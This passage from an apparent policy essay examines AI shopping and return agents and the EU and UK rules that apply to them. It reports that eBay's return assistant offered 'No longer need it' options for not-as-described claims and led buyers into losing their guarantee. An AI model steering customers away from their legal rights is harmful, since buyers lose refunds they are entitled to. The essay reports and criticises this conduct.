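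*eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse* (Morton, 2026) describes a buyer who ordered a men's large jacket and received a women's large in a different model. The buyer says they chose "Not as Described", but none of the assistant's follow-up options fitted the problem. They picked the closest one, about fit, and explained the rest in a message to the seller. The seller refused the return, and eBay closed the case in the seller's favour.

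The buyer then tried the assistant with a spray they had bought. When they selected "The item isn't as described", it offered suitable reasons, such as a faulty nozzle, but also "No longer need it" and "Ordered the wrong size by mistake". Other users found that buyers who could not upload photographs saw a button marked "Continue under seller's policy", without a clear warning that pressing it might lose them the guarantee. One user who pressed it reached a summary that gave the reason for the return as "No longer needed".

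The screenshots are good evidence that the assistant can misclassify a valid claim, but a few users' tests can't show how often it does or whether eBay intended it. eBay has a sound reason to ask for photographs, since some buyers invent faults, and a model that generates reasons from a listing could easily produce bad ones by accident. But a refused return preserves the sale and eBay's commission, so eBay has less reason to fix this mistake quickly than it would if the assistant refunded too many people.

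eBay could solve this with a few simple changes. It could lock the category once the buyer has chosen it, let the buyer describe the problem in their own words, and require a separate confirmation before anyone gives up the guarantee. It could also publish how many claims the assistant moves from one category to the other. These changes would also help buyer agents, because an agent told to return a jacket could press the wrong button as easily as the buyer could.

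### What outside oversight adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives suspended sellers some of the protections they otherwise lack. An online platform that removes or demotes a listing, withholds payment or suspends an account for breaking its terms must give a specific reason and disclose whether software made the decision. The seller has at least six months to complain free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, the seller can turn to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Small platforms are exempt from the complaint rules.

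Under this law, Amazon would have to tell a European merchant which term a banned repricing tool had broken. The law is less useful to the jacket buyer, whose dispute was about a refund, not a listing or an account. It also may not help a shopper whose account stays open while the marketplace blocks their agent.

The Act puts further duties on sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, including Amazon's store. Each year they must assess the serious risks their service creates, including risks to consumer protection, act to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. Amazon argued that a shop should not face these duties, but the EU's General Court rejected the argument in November 2025. The assessment could cover how Amazon's own agent ranks products or how its rules for agents affect shoppers, but Amazon does the assessment itself, so much depends on how well the auditors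 and the European Commission check it.

Vetted researchers can also request internal data from these large sites to study such risks. A research team could ask for the offers an operator's agent considered and the one it recommended, and test directly whether the agent favoured the operator's own goods. Experiments from outside can only estimate this. The study has to concern risks within the Union, and the operator can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

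The Digital Markets Act deals more directly with conflicts of interest. It applies to "gatekeepers", large companies that businesses depend on to reach customers. Amazon was designated a gatekeeper for its marketplace in 2023. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products more favourably than others' similar products. The Act's definition of ranking includes virtual assistants and cases where the customer receives only one result, so it fits an agent that recommends a single kettle. Gatekeepers also may not stop sellers from charging less elsewhere, or use sellers' private data to compete against them.

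None of these rules clearly requires Amazon to let Muse shop in its store. A gatekeeper must give customers, or a company they authorise, continuous access to the data they generate on the platform. This could let an agent read a shopper's past orders, but that is different from placing a new one. Regulators would have to decide whether it is unfair treatment for a gatekeeper to block every outside agent while offering its own.

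Consumer law fills some of the remaining gaps. In 2026 guidance, Britain's CMA told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do to customers, much as they are for what their employees do. A business whose assistant talked buyers out of their legal rights could not blame the software or its supplier. The same principle decided the Air Canada case. A regulator can also apply it to a pattern of small losses that no single buyer would take to court.

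Shared standards would help where each operator sees only part of an agent's conduct. Reid and colleagues list agent identity among the areas that still lack standards. If sites also used the same set of reasons for refusing agents, a supplier or regulator could compare refusals and notice if one site rejected every rival agent on "security" grounds while other sites admitted them.

### The case against regulating early

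Agents placed perhaps one order in several thousand in late 2026, and most of the harms described so far come from simulations, tests or older software. A law written now could therefore require the wrong design. Shopify went from requiring a final human review to giving agents tools for its checkout in about a year, and a statute copying the earlier rule would have banned the later approach. Reid and colleagues warn that some ways of supervising agents rely on features of current models that may not last, which is a good reason not to write those methods into law.

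Regulation can also strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain, because Amazon can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a small marketplace. Requiring marketplaces to admit every agent would be particularly risky, because a site like The RealReal would have to prove that an agent was harmful before stopping it from tying up stock. Competition may solve part of the problem without any law, since merchants who want agents' business can sell through sites that allow agents.

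Competition works slowly, though, when most of a merchant's customers use one site. The courts are also too slow for a merchant who loses the featured offer. If the FTC's trial starts on time, it will begin three and a half years after the agency sued, and Tech Policy Press notes that the judge will consider remedies in separate proceedings.

The objections are strongest against rules about how agents must work or which ones a marketplace must admit. They are much weaker against duties to give reasons, hear appeals and treat the operator's own agent like any other, because those duties make sense however the technology changes. Lawmakers could adopt these duties now, with lighter versions for small sites, and wait to decide whether marketplaces must admit agents until researchers have measured how much shoppers lose when agents are blocked.
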